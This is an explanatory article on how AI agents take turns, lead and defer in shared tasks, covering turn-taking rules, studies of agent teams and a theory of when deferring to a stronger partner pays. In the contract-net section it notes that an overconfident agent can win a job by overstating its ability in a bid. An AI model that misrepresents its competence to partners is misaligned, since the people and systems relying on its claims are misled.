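# Turn-taking, leadership and deference among AI agents

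## What it means for an AI agent to lead, take turns or defer

Turn-taking, leadership and deference are how the parties to a joint task settle who acts next, who sets the direction and who gives way. People settle much of this by rank and habit. AI agents, which are language models that act over several steps, sending messages or using tools toward a goal, face the same questions. Some agents now work together in unstructured collaboration, where nobody has fixed their roles, speaking order or message format in advance. The central question is whether an agent can recognise a more capable partner, and whether it defers when, and only when, it should.

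Suppose an online bookshop stops receiving payments at midnight, and two agents try to fix the problem. The shop's agent, Alder, runs on a large, expensive model. The payment company's agent, Birch, runs on a small, cheap one. They can try only one repair at a time, and both must agree to it. Alder suggests undoing a software update the shop installed at 11:50 p.m. Birch objects that, according to the payment company's records, the shop's security certificate expired at midnight, and suggests renewing it. The certificate is the file that proves the shop's identity to the payment system. Alder answers that the update changed the checkout page just before the failure and is almost certainly the cause. Birch says this makes sense and agrees to undo the update. The expired certificate was the cause, and the shop stays closed for another hour.

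A conversation like this consists of text passed back and forth. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness" of ordinary computer code that prepares the model's input, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. When Alder produces a message, the software adds it to the text that Birch's model will read. Birch's model reads the dialogue so far, along with its own instructions and any private information it holds, and adds a reply. A turn is one such message or action, after which another agent may respond. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but the partner does not normally see it. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), for instance, each side replies from the history visible to it, and the model's reasoning stays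 private. Birch therefore has to judge Alder by what Alder writes and does. Birch does not know which model it is talking to unless its instructions mention it.

### Speaking, proposing, refusing and prevailing

The partnership in the bookshop exchange was unequal, even though each agent took two of the four turns. A turn can contain a question, a fact, an apology or just "agreed", and these need not move the work in any direction. A proposal does, because it puts forward the next action or answer for the others to accept or refuse. An agent leads when it makes the proposals that the others follow, or sets the terms on which they choose. Alder could have led without proposing anything, for example by opening with a list of the shop's last few software changes and asking which one to undo first. Birch would then have had the choice, but only among software faults.

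Dialogue researchers drew a similar distinction long before language models could hold a conversation. Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, examined how control over a conversation passes from one speaker to another. Chu-Carroll and Brown, in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, argued that a single notion of control was too coarse and split it into dialogue initiative, the lead in what the conversation is about, and task initiative, the lead in the plan itself. In their example, a student wants to take a course on natural language processing to meet a seminar requirement. An adviser who replies only that the student lacks the prerequisite has taken the dialogue initiative but offered no new plan. If the adviser also recommends distributed programming instead, the adviser has taken the task initiative too. Birch likewise took both kinds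 of initiative when it gave a reason against Alder's repair and proposed another, and then it gave both up.

A message is a proposal only if the recipient has the right to refuse it. In *Establishing joint decisions in a dyad*, Stevanovic (2012) recorded Finnish pastors and cantors planning church services, and observed that a proposal presents the future action as depending on the recipient's approval. An announcement reports a decision already made, while advice leaves the decision to the recipient. A politely worded message can still be an announcement, as in "I'm undoing the update now, hope that's fine."

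Not every "yes" amounts to a joint decision. In Stevanovic's account, the recipient of a proposal has to establish access to what it is about, agree with it, and commit to the action, and agreement presupposes access. One cantor, asked about a hymn, first looked it up in the hymnal. Birch committed to undoing the update based only on Alder's description, without looking at the shop's update log, so its consent was weak.

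Whose view prevails depends on more than who holds which rights. *Deontic Authority in Interaction* describes what conversation analysts call deontic authority, the power to decide on courses of action, which others can go along with or resist. It differs from the authority that comes from knowing what is true. Birch had the relevant knowledge and a full veto, and its view still lost. A veto also only lets an agent block action. Birch could have blocked Alder's repair all night, but it needed Alder's agreement to renew the certificate.

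### Capability, expertise and being right

Alder is generally more capable because its model is stronger, which means only that it scores higher than Birch's when each model does this sort of task alone. Birch has task expertise, which is private knowledge relevant to the job, in this case the payment company's records. Birch is also right about the fault. General capability, task expertise and being right are separate advantages, and different agents can have them. If the records had been a day out of date, Birch would still have had its expertise but would have been wrong.

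Experiments have to distinguish between leading, taking turns and deferring, or their results mean little. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) make one team member the expert in some tasks by giving it facts that the rest lack. On ordinary test questions, they count whichever model does best on the particular problem as the expert, because weaker models sometimes succeed where stronger ones fail.

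Always deferring to the partner that is stronger on average can be a good rule when an agent knows nothing else, but the team then gets wrong every question that only the weaker partner would have answered correctly. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly alone and another answers 60. A team that always follows the stronger model gets 80. A team that could always follow whichever member was right would get between 80 and 100, depending on how many of the stronger model's 20 mistakes the weaker one avoids.

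Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. An expert has a substantial body of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an expert, correctly or not. Among agents, a well-known model name or an impressive job title in the instructions could create such a reputation. A confident tone may do so too. Alder said "almost certainly" when its only evidence was the timing of the update.

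### Recognition, deference and influence

Recognition is correctly judging which partner is more capable, in general or on the question at hand. Deference is adopting a partner's proposal or answer in place of one's own because of who the partner is or how it appears. Influence is how much one agent's view changes the final outcome, whether or not anyone judged that agent more capable. The words overlap in everyday use, but small changes to the bookshop story show how they differ.

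An agent can recognise that its partner is better placed to judge and still not defer. For example, Alder notes in its private reasoning that Birch can see the certificate records and is the better judge of this fault. Alder refuses the renewal anyway, and the two argue until their time runs out. Neither agent has deferred, and neither view has affected the outcome.

Suppose Birch gives way only because Alder's message is longer and more confident than its own. This is deference without recognition, because Birch has not correctly judged anyone's ability. If the agents then find that the shop's system won't allow the update to be undone, and renew the certificate because it is the only repair left, Birch has deferred but Alder's view did not determine which repair they made.

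An agent can also influence another that doesn't defer to it. Birch might open the update log, find that the update did alter the checkout page, and agree with Alder for that reason. Alder has changed the outcome, but Birch would have agreed even if a stranger had pointed out the log. This is persuasion, and whether it is good or bad depends on the evidence and little on the partner.

An experimenter who sees only that Birch changed its answer cannot tell whether it was persuaded or deferred. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which studies people taking advice from AI systems, similarly distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour an observer can see, from trust, which is an attitude. Either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general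 and reject one piece of advice. To find out why an agent changed its answer, an experimenter has to vary one thing at a time, for instance by removing the partner's reasons and leaving only its answer, or by revealing who the partner is. Pappu and colleagues do the second to separate a team's failure to identify its expert from its failure to use an expert it already knows about.

### What reliable deference requires

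An agent defers reliably if it uses evidence available during the exchange to yield when its partner is right and keep its position when its partner is wrong.

Yielding and holding firm need separate measures, because a test that includes only mistaken peers would give a perfect score to an agent that never changes its answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measures both in a study of conformity, in which a model gives up its own answer to match what other agents say. Each model first answers every question alone. On the questions it got wrong, the experimenters tell it that its peers agree on the correct answer, and Receptivity is the share on which it switches to that answer. On the questions it got right, they tell it that its peers agree on a wrong answer, and Resistance is the share on which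 it keeps its own. An agent that always agrees with its peers has perfect Receptivity and no Resistance, while one that never listens has the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues arrive at much the same pair for human decision-makers, and they also require an initial answer before any advice. They leave out cases in which the adviser confirms that answer, because nobody can tell whether the person deferred to the adviser unless the two first disagreed.

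How often an agent defers is a poor measure of how well it judges when to defer. Suppose two agents each disagree with a partner ten times, and the partner is right in five of those cases and the agent in the rest. Both agents defer five times. The first defers only when the partner is right and ends with ten correct answers, while the second defers only when the partner is wrong and ends with none. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make this distinction for people using AI advice in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They treat the loss from following advice too often or too rarely separately from the loss from failing to tell when to follow it.

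The requirement about evidence rules out judging deference in hindsight. Guo and colleagues object to definitions that call reliance appropriate whenever the advice turns out to be correct, because they conflate estimating how likely the adviser is to be right with deciding whether to follow the advice given that estimate. Their standard is what a rational decision-maker would do with the same information. By that standard an agent can defer sensibly and still sometimes be wrong, which seems right, since no agent knows the right answer while it works. This does not excuse Birch, because it could see that the certificate had expired, which is enough to stop payments whatever the update did.

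Where might the evidence come from? A listener who faces conflicting experts can assess the issue itself or assess the reliability of the speakers, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* puts the choice in a later reply to Goldman. For the second route Goldman lists five sources:

- the arguments that each expert offers, including how well each answers the other's objections
- agreement from further experts
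- appraisals by third parties, among them formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- past track records

Two agents that have just met have few of these. Birch can examine Alder's argument. It can also notice that a shop's agent may have a reason to prefer one explanation of the fault, though so may a payment company's agent. It has no track record or third opinion to consult. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a doubtful sign of mastery, since coaching and polish can produce them. They must be an even weaker sign among language models, nearly all of which write fluently.

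Agents also differ from Goldman's novice, who has no opinion in the field, or none worth using. An agent usually has its own answer, which puts it closer to what Goldman calls the expert/expert problem, in which a scientist judges a colleague partly by whether the colleague's views match the scientist's own. If a weaker agent judges a stronger partner this way, it will mark the partner down where its own answers are wrong, which is where the partner could help it most.

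### Why the question arises

Systems can avoid some of these difficulties by setting the agents' roles in advance. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes centralised designs, in which a manager agent divides up the task and combines the results, and decentralised ones, in which agents deal with each other as peers. But somebody must have the power to appoint the manager. When a shop's agent meets a payment company's agent, there may be nobody with that power.

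*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents solving mazes in pairs, asks whether agents can recognise the more capable partner and "dynamically defer". Independently developed agents will have different information, tools and permissions when they meet. No one can write a communication protocol for every situation in which they might meet, or force all the parties to use it, so the agents will have to work things out in conversation. Natural language is flexible enough for that, though Bădică and colleagues caution that it brings back the ambiguity that formal agent languages were meant to remove.

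Research on cooperation between strangers predates language models. An earlier version of the maze paper, *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), traces it to "ad hoc teamwork", a field that Bowling and McCracken introduced in 2005 to study agents that collaborate without prior coordination. Much of that work assumed that the agents could not communicate, or could do so only through a narrow protocol that both already knew. Agents that can argue in plain English can explain what they know, but they can also persuade each other to abandon correct beliefs.

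Cost makes it likely that models of unequal ability will work together. In one of the standard arrangements that Bădică and colleagues list, a powerful model handles the reasoning while a smaller one processes data. When the agents belong to different organisations, the mismatch may be unplanned. Davidson and colleagues point out that one party can choose a weaker model to save money, and the other party has no say.

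Researchers have studied how AI agents lead, take turns and defer when they talk freely during a shared task, when a team knows which member is the expert, and when stronger and weaker models exchange answers. Other experiments script one partner so that only the tested model can respond freely, let an agent consult the same partners repeatedly, or give a team a leader. Researchers have also studied coding agents that share a software project, a setting closer to ordinary work.

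## Rules for who speaks or acts next

In the bookshop exchange, Alder spoke first, and Birch's better idea came up only as an objection. Nobody had made Alder the leader, but the software that carried their messages had to run one of the two models first. Even unstructured collaboration needs a way to choose who goes next. The methods in use differ in who may propose, who may refuse, and what happens when the agents get stuck.

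### Strict alternation

Under strict alternation the agents take turns, and an action goes ahead only when one agent accepts what the other has proposed.

```
open_proposal = none
speaker = first agent
repeat until the turn limit:
    speaker reads the conversation
    if speaker accepts open_proposal: carry it out and stop
    open_proposal = speaker's own proposal, if it makes one
    speaker = the other agent
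stop without a decision
```

Either agent can propose and either can refuse. No rule resolves a disagreement, so if neither agent gives way, they will repeat the same two proposals until they reach the turn limit.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, used a loop of this kind to test whether agents can pool what they know. In one task, two agents plan a menu for two guests. Each agent sees about half of the ingredients in stock and one guest's scores for the dishes, and a menu that needs more ingredients than are in stock earns nothing. The program checks for agreement after every message and stops after six rounds if there is none. Pairs of GPT-5.1 agents earned 95.6% of the best possible reward, almost as much as a single GPT-5.1 agent that saw all the information (96.7%). Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini agents earned 12.1%, although the same model working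 alone with all the information earned 94.6%. The smaller model could plan a menu but had trouble exchanging the facts and agreeing on a workable one, and taking equal turns did not fix that.

### When both agents wait, or both act

A rule can give an agent a turn but can't make the agent do anything useful with it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Your Co-Workers Matter*, where pairs of agents built structures out of coloured blocks. Neither agent led, and each knew only its own part of the design and its own stock of blocks. In each round, an agent could place or remove a block, send a message, end the task, or wait.

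Basic agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often stopped once they had finished their own part, even though their partner still needed help. This happened in 56% of the tasks in which an agent lacked blocks that its partner had, and in 42% of those in which one part had to stand on top of the other. Wu and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and attributed 25% of the errors in the stacking tasks to agents not asking their partner for information. They attributed a larger share, 55.6%, to agents dropping their own goal to help with the partner's, which looks more like too much deference than too little initiative. Prompts that told each agent to infer its partner's goals and to review its own conduct, including whether to take the lead, raised the completion rate by 30 percentage points. Both models are long obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but two agents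 can still end up waiting for each other under any rule that permits waiting.

The opposite failure is a collision, in which both agents do the same job. *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (de Carvalho Silva and Macharet, 2025) simulated rescue missions in which every agent broadcast a message about its actions or plans after each step. In one test with two victims, two agents each carried exactly the supplies that a different victim needed, so the agent that moved first had to leave the urgent victim to its partner. Half of the models failed to save both victims, often because an agent set off for the victim it couldn't help. One model that succeeded had its two agents in the same room seven times, often because one was following the other, compared with once for a simple program with fixed rules.

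All the agents could read each other's plans, but they did not have to stay out of the way of a plan another agent had broadcast. Some teams of coding agents add that requirement with task locks in a shared file.

### Round robin, random order and selectors

With three or more agents, alternation becomes round robin, in which the agents speak in a fixed cycle. In the Agent Framework, a toolkit from Microsoft for building systems of several agents, a program called an orchestrator passes each message to all the other agents and picks the next speaker. The round-robin version takes one line:

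```
next_speaker = participants[round_number mod number_of_participants]
```

AG2, a rival toolkit, also offers random order and lets a human user name each speaker. Under both round robin and random order, any agent can make a suggestion on its turn. Neither rule includes a way to accept or refuse a suggestion, so the developer has to add one. Often only a cap on the number of messages ends a deadlock.

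In an example from Microsoft, a copywriter and a reviewer take turns improving a slogan, and the chat ends when the reviewer's message contains the word "approve". The reviewer can therefore hold up the slogan until the chat reaches its cap of ten turns. However, the sample code only searches for the word, so a reviewer that wrote "I cannot approve this" would also end the chat.

In a fixed cycle, each agent gets a turn even when it has nothing to add. The usual remedy is to have another model choose the next speaker.

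```
after each message:
    show the selector model the conversation and the list of agents
    next_speaker = the agent it names
    if it names nobody, or several agents: ask again, up to a limit
```

A selector makes no proposals about the task, but it controls who can, since an agent it never calls on can neither propose nor refuse. In Microsoft's sample, the selector's instructions are to start with a researcher, move on to a writer, and finish only once both have contributed. The selector can end the discussion itself; otherwise, the discussion stops at four messages. Using a selector works when it can tell who has something useful to say. If it mistakes fluency for competence, it can shut out the best-informed agent even though no one has disagreed with that agent.

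### Bidding to speak

Agents can also decide for themselves when to speak, as people do. In 1974, Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson described the rules people follow in conversation. If the current speaker picks someone, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak next. If the speaker picks nobody, anyone else may start. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue.

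Nonomura and Mori (2024), in *Who Speaks Next?*, turned these rules into software for four agents playing a murder-mystery game. Each agent plays a character with private knowledge, secrets and personal missions, and the group must identify the murderer. Before each turn, every agent writes a private thought, chooses whether to speak or listen, and rates the thought's importance from 0 to 9.

```
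if the last message addressed a particular agent: that agent speaks
else if any agents chose "speak": the one with the highest score speaks
else: the last speaker continues
```

The program breaks ties at random. A language model checks whether each message calls for a reply, and from which agent. If a reply is needed, the program tells the chosen agent what kind to give, such as an answer to a question.

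The experiment compared this full system with two simpler ones. In one, the agents spoke in a random order that changed every round, so they all had the same number of turns. In the other, they bid for every turn and nobody could pick the next speaker. Nonomura and Mori generated 50 conversations of ten turns with each system and had GPT-4 count the messages that derailed the conversation, for example by ignoring a question or repeating an earlier message. The full system typically produced about one such message per conversation, while the simpler systems produced one to eight.

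In the sample conversations under random order, three characters in a row questioned a man called Takeshi before he got a turn to answer. With bidding alone, the character Kozue took five turns in a row, questioning two people who had no chance to reply. She later asked Takeshi the same question twice in a row. Kozue's agent kept rating its own thoughts as the most important, and the rule had no way to override those ratings.

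The researchers also scored the conversations themselves, awarding points for revealing clues and drawing inferences. Scores for the full system centred on about 8 points, against about 4 for the others. Naming the murderer was worth ten points, so a typical conversation under the full system shared more information but did not solve the case. In one low-scoring example, the group spent six of its ten turns on a lipstick without learning the truth about it. GPT-4 did not rate the full system's conversations as significantly more coherent than those in random order, perhaps because every question eventually gets an answer when agents have equal turns.

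The study makes a good case for letting a speaker choose who answers. The bids are a less convincing way to find the right speaker. They measure how important an agent considers its own thought, which is a poor guide to competence if the weaker agent is also more confident. The system also has no procedure for accepting or refusing a proposal, so an agent can hold the floor for the whole conversation without any other agent having agreed to its plan.

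### Handing over the conversation

In a hand-off, the current speaker passes control of the whole job to an agent of its choice.

```
the active agent reads the conversation
if it calls hand_off(target), and that route exists: target becomes active
else: it replies, and control returns to the user
```

Under Microsoft's documented hand-off rules, no central program manages the conversation, and the receiving agent takes over the whole task. Developers still limit which agents can hand tasks to which others. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) describes an online shop with four agents, for first contact, orders, returns and fraud. The returns agent can pass a suspicious case to the fraud agent, but the fraud agent can't pass it on to any other agent. The active agent's model decides whether to hand over a case by reading a short description of each route, such as "Suspected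 return fraud or abuse" for the route from returns to fraud.

The receiving agent cannot refuse a transfer. It can return the case only if the developer has provided a route back, and two agents with routes to each other can pass a customer back and forth. If the active agent replies without transferring the case, the conversation stops until the user writes again. An experimental setting in the Python version instead sends the agent a standard instruction to continue without the user, and Microsoft lets developers limit how many turns this can last.

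Hand-off depends more directly than the other rules on the active agent noticing that another agent is better placed to do the job. It has to notice this before it spoils the work, and an agent that wrongly believes it can manage will never call the hand-off tool. The maze experiments include a planned variant, the relay, in which a strong model starts and then hands over to a weaker one.

### Bidding for the job

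Agents can compete for work as well as for a turn to speak. The classic scheme is the contract net protocol, which Smith proposed in 1980 for networks of computers that solve a problem together. An agent with work to give out acts as manager, and the others decide whether to offer to do it.

```
manager announces the task, who may bid, and a deadline
each suitable agent sends a bid or stays silent
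manager awards the task to the best bidder
the winner does the work and reports the result
```

No agent is permanently a manager. The winner of a contract can split it up and announce the pieces, and a manager can bid on another agent's task. The choice is mutual, since bidders pick which announcements to answer and the manager picks among the bids. An agent refuses a task by not bidding. If nobody bids before the deadline, the manager can change the terms and announce the task again, or do the work itself.

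Because the manager awards each job to one agent, two agents are unlikely to end up doing the same work. The rule-based program in the rescue study also reduces duplicate work, without any messages, because each agent skips any victim whom a closer agent can fully help. That rule depends on distance and supplies, which are easy to check, whereas a manager has to decide whether to believe a language model that claims in its bid to be good at debugging payment systems. Since a contract net gives the work to the best bid, an overconfident agent can win a job by overstating its ability.

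### A leader who decides

The last arrangement lets everyone contribute but reserves the decision for one agent.

```
repeat until the turn limit:
    each worker gives information, comments or suggests a plan
    the leader replies, or decides and ends the discussion
```

Wang and colleagues used this rule in a second task, in which a leader and two workers divide jobs among themselves. Each agent knows its own supplies and only part of the shared budget. All three can propose an allocation, but only the leader can make the final decision and end the discussion. The workers can't veto a decision, but an indecisive leader can block one, because no one else can end the discussion before the turns run out.

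GPT-5.1 teams earned 80.3% of the possible reward here, less than on the menus. The job-allocation problem is also harder, so the lower score does not show that leaders make things worse. The study also does not compare a strong leader with a weak one, because the leader and workers all ran on the same model.

In some runs the agents could consult a solver, a program that calculates the best plan from the facts they give it. On this task the solver's last plan would have earned GPT-5.1 teams 96.7%, but their final decision never exactly matched it, and they earned 76.1%. When Wang and colleagues read through such cases, they found agents setting the solver's answer aside and attempting the arithmetic themselves. Giving an agent the power to decide does little good if it won't defer to good advice. Some teams also let their managers send work back, which is covered with the evidence on appointed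 leaders.

### One fault under three rules

The bookshop fault shows how much the rule alone can affect the outcome. Alder still suspects the software update, and Birch still knows the certificate has expired. Suppose each agent proposes its own repair when it gets the chance, objects once to the other's, and gives way if the other insists. Under alternation and bidding to speak, both must agree before either acts. Under a leader, the other agent may comment once.

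| Rule | Who opens or leads | What happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | Alder | Birch objects, Alder insists, Birch gives way | Undo the update (wrong) |
| Alternation | Birch | Alder objects, Birch insists, Alder gives way | Renew the certificate (right) |
| Bidding to speak | Alder, which scores 8 every turn to Birch's 6 | Birch never gets a turn, so it can't agree | None |
| Leader decides | Alder | Birch comments, Alder goes ahead | Undo the update (wrong) |
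| Leader decides | Birch | Alder comments, Birch goes ahead | Renew the certificate (right) |

Putting the stronger model first leads here to the wrong repair or to none, although the rule seems prudent and might have worked with a different fault. Letting the speaker pick who answers would get Birch to speak under the bidding rule, since Alder's "Shall we undo the update?" would oblige Birch to reply. With only two agents, though, that mostly turns bidding back into alternation, with the more insistent agent going first.

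Real agents behave less predictably than these. They may ask for evidence, and checking the certificate would settle the matter under any rule that gave Birch a turn.

### What message standards leave open

All these rules depend on somebody controlling the software that runs them. Agents from different companies may share only a message standard. The best-known is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025 and updated to version 1.0 in March 2026. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the standard covers tasks, messages, the products of tasks, and the cards that describe agents.

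A2A does give the two sides different roles. A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A* calls the side that opens the exchange the client and the side that receives the request the remote agent. The client writes the task, so it has the first chance to set the terms. The remote agent can ask for more input or turn the task down, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists "rejected" among the states that end a task. These roles are enough for ordering a service, but they leave open who should lead when two agents have to make a decision together, or which request takes priority if each sends the other a task at the same moment. If Birch had made contact first and asked for a new certificate, Birch would have been the client, and Alder could still have refused.

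The standard also does little to help an agent judge its partner. Ghumare explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so a client does not learn which model the other agent runs on, what tools it has or how it plans. The client does see the list of skills on the card, but the other agent's owner writes that list, and Ghumare advises treating its examples more like product copy than documentation.

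## When deferring to a partner pays: the theory

Even if two agents' cards carried honest test scores, so that each knew how good the other was, they would still have to decide what to do when they disagreed.

Agents A and B, the earlier pair of models, answer 80% and 60% of questions correctly when working alone. We assume that the questions are yes-or-no and that the agents' errors are independent, so B is as accurate on the questions A gets wrong as on the others. Multiplying the probabilities then gives the expected results for 100 questions. For example, A is expected to be right and B wrong on 100 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 of them.

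| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 48 | 32 |
| A wrong | 12 | 8 |

With only two possible answers, the agents agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so they disagree on 32 + 12 = 44 questions. They both get 48 questions right, and the rest of their score depends on how they settle the 44 disagreements. Always following A gets 32 of them right, for a total score of 80%. Tossing a coin gets 22 right on average, for 70%, and choosing correctly every time gets all 44, for 92%.

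Now suppose they choose case by case and pick the right agent in a share *p* of the disagreements. They score 48 + 44*p*, which is more than 80 only if *p* is above 32/44, or 72.7%. Always following A already picks the right agent that often. If they picked correctly three times out of four, they would gain 9 of the 12 questions that only B gets right and lose 8 of the 32 that only A gets right, which would raise the score by one point, to 81%. If they picked correctly two times out of three, they would score about 77% and would do better always following A.

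### When both make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that A and B make independent errors. The next table keeps A at 80% and B at 60% but varies how many questions both get wrong.

| Both wrong (per 100) | Disagreements | Score with perfect choice | Share of disagreements to get right to beat A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100% | over 66.7% |
| 8 (independent) | 44 | 92% | over 72.7% |
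| 14 | 32 | 86% | over 81.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 80% | impossible |

As A's and B's mistakes overlap more, B is right less often when A is wrong, so A has to choose more accurately when to defer for deferring to help. In the last row, B is never right when A is wrong, so A should never defer.

Shared mistakes also make agreement weaker evidence. With independent errors, an answer that A and B share is right in 48 cases out of 56, or 86%. With 14 shared mistakes, it is right in 54 out of 68, or 79%, which is no better than A's answer alone. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* when they combined the confidence of two debating models. They had to discount the confidence given by formulas that treated the models as independent, because it was too high.

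Real models often err on the same questions. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a Llama model was wrong on 77% of the questions that a DeepSeek model got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Two strong models from one company may therefore gain the least from consulting each other.

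Choosing well among several models' answers could usually improve on the best single model, but this gain is hard to achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions in a test of Colombian law, yet a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 models on a hard set of multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 85%, while always picking a correct answer when any model gave one would have scored 97%. On an easier mix of questions, Chen tested programs that choose a model for each question, and they captured almost none of the possible gain. One of them, the language model GPT-5-mini, read each question along with a summary of every model's strengths, but it sent every question to the model with the best overall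 score.

Chen's programs saw only the question. Agents in conversation also see each other's answers and reasons, so they might choose better.

### How opinions move in a discussion

Nobody in a conversation calculates *p*. Each agent shifts its view somewhat after reading the others, and a joint answer comes out of those shifts. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, describe the process with an equation that Friedkin and Johnsen proposed in 1990 for opinions in groups of people. Each agent's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer, and it changes from round to round as follows:

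```
b_i(t+1) = γ_i · s_i
         + (1 − γ_i) · α_i · b_i(t)
         + (1 − γ_i) · (1 − α_i) · Σ_j w_ij · b_j(t)
```

Here *s_i* is agent *i*'s belief before the discussion and *b_i(t)* is its belief after round *t*. The agent's next belief is a weighted average of its original belief, its current belief and its partners' current beliefs. Its stubbornness, γ_i, is the weight between 0 and 1 that its original belief gets in every round. A fraction α_i of the remaining weight goes to its current belief, and the rest is divided among its partners according to the weights *w_ij*.

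Suppose A starts 90% sure that the answer is yes, while B is only 30% sure. A has a stubbornness of 0.5 and B of 0.1, and α is 0.5 for both. After one round A drops to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%, and B rises to 57%. If they continue, A settles at 85% and B at 75%. Their average is 80%, the same as giving A's original belief five-sixths of the weight and B's one-sixth. Swapping the two stubbornness values lowers the average to 40%, so the pair now leans towards no, although neither agent has any new information. B has gained influence only because it is now more stubborn.

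Bause and colleagues found that the values of these numbers that best fit their discussions varied a lot from one question to the next. If the values were the same for every question, the discussion would amount to a fixed weighted average of the agents' first opinions, which software could compute without any talking. Bause and colleagues conclude that a group of agents works like a "mixture of experts", a design in which a component called a router sets how much each expert counts for each input. In a group of agents, the conversation sets these weights, without a trained router.

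The equation matched their data closely, but they fitted its parameters to each question separately, which makes a close match easier to achieve. Some of the variation between questions could be noise from fitting so many parameters to one short discussion. Under the equation, stubborn agents that start apart should also stay somewhat apart, as A and B do above, but the agents in their discussions consistently reached consensus.

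Another limit is that beliefs in this model can never leave the range they started in, so A and B could talk forever without either becoming 95% sure of yes. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), groups of three agents diagnosed diseases from symptoms. Confidence in the correct disease rose more than ten points above any agent's starting value in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, but in only about a quarter of those with Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20b. The study covers just ten cases. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), opinions again largely followed the equation, except with Mistral Large. The equation seems to be a reasonable first approximation for only some LLMs.

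### What a group needs to beat its best member

The routing view lets Bause and colleagues work out when a group does better than its best member would alone. They score beliefs by Brier loss, the squared distance between the probabilities an agent gives and the truth, so lower is better. The group wins if

specialisation gain + local diversity > routing regret.

Specialisation gain is how much better the group could do by relying on the best agent for each question than by relying on the best agent overall. It is large when different agents are good at different things, and zero when one agent is best at everything.

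Local diversity is the benefit of averaging beliefs that differ. If the answer is yes, A's 90% belief in yes has a loss of 0.02 and B's 30% has a loss of 0.98, for an average of 0.50. An even blend of the two beliefs puts 60% on yes and has a loss of 0.32, so the diversity is the difference, 0.18. A would have done better alone on this question, so diversity by itself does not justify averaging.

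Routing regret is the performance lost by giving weight to the wrong agents. It is zero if all the weight goes to the best agent for the question, and it grows as weight moves to worse ones.

The 72.7% threshold is a special case of this condition. If each wrong answer counts as one point of loss, A loses 20 points in 100 questions and a perfect chooser loses 8, so the specialisation gain is at most 12 points. Diversity is zero because the pair adopts one agent's answer whole. The regret is the number of disagreements the pair settles wrongly, 44 × (1 − *p*). The pair beats A if 12 is greater than 44 × (1 − *p*), which again requires *p* to be above 72.7%.

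The gain reaches 12 points only if the agents' initial beliefs show which of them is right, because Bause and colleagues define the best agent for a question by what those beliefs reveal. If A and B each answer only yes or no, A is more likely to be right whenever they disagree, and the gain is zero.

How often a group can misroute questions and still beat its best member depends on how specialised its members are. Bause and colleagues consider an ideal case in which each agent knows one field and guesses at everything else. With five such agents and equal numbers of questions in each field, the group beats its best member if it finds the right specialist more than one time in five. Copies of one model, or a strong generalist paired with a weak one, are very far from this ideal.

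The condition is exact, but it only splits the difference between the group's loss and its best member's loss into parts, and nobody can calculate those parts without knowing the right answers. An agent in the middle of a conversation therefore needs a sign of competence that it can observe.

### Confidence as a stand-in for competence

Confidence is the obvious candidate, because an agent can show it even at a first meeting, through its wording and how firmly it holds its position. If confident agents are more stubborn, confidence also enters the equation directly, because stubborn agents get more weight.

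Bause and colleagues tested this on teams of five agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds, with every agent reading what all the others wrote. Each team ran on a single model, either GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen2.5 models. In some teams, instructions gave the agents different roles, such as doctor or careless student, or different writing styles. The researchers measured confidence by how concentrated an agent's initial probabilities were. On a yes-or-no question, a 50% belief would score 0, a 70% belief about 0.12 and a 90% belief about 0.53.

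Confident agents switched to the majority's answer less often and ended up with more influence. An agent's confidence relative to the others predicted its influence better than its confidence alone. A statistical model that used confidence, agreement with the group and similar measures identified the most influential agent about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Influence usually went to one agent or a few, so these discussions were closer to choosing one member's answer than to averaging everyone's. More competent agents also tended to gain influence, but that link was weaker. An agent's assigned role mattered too, which suggests that sounding like an expert helps.

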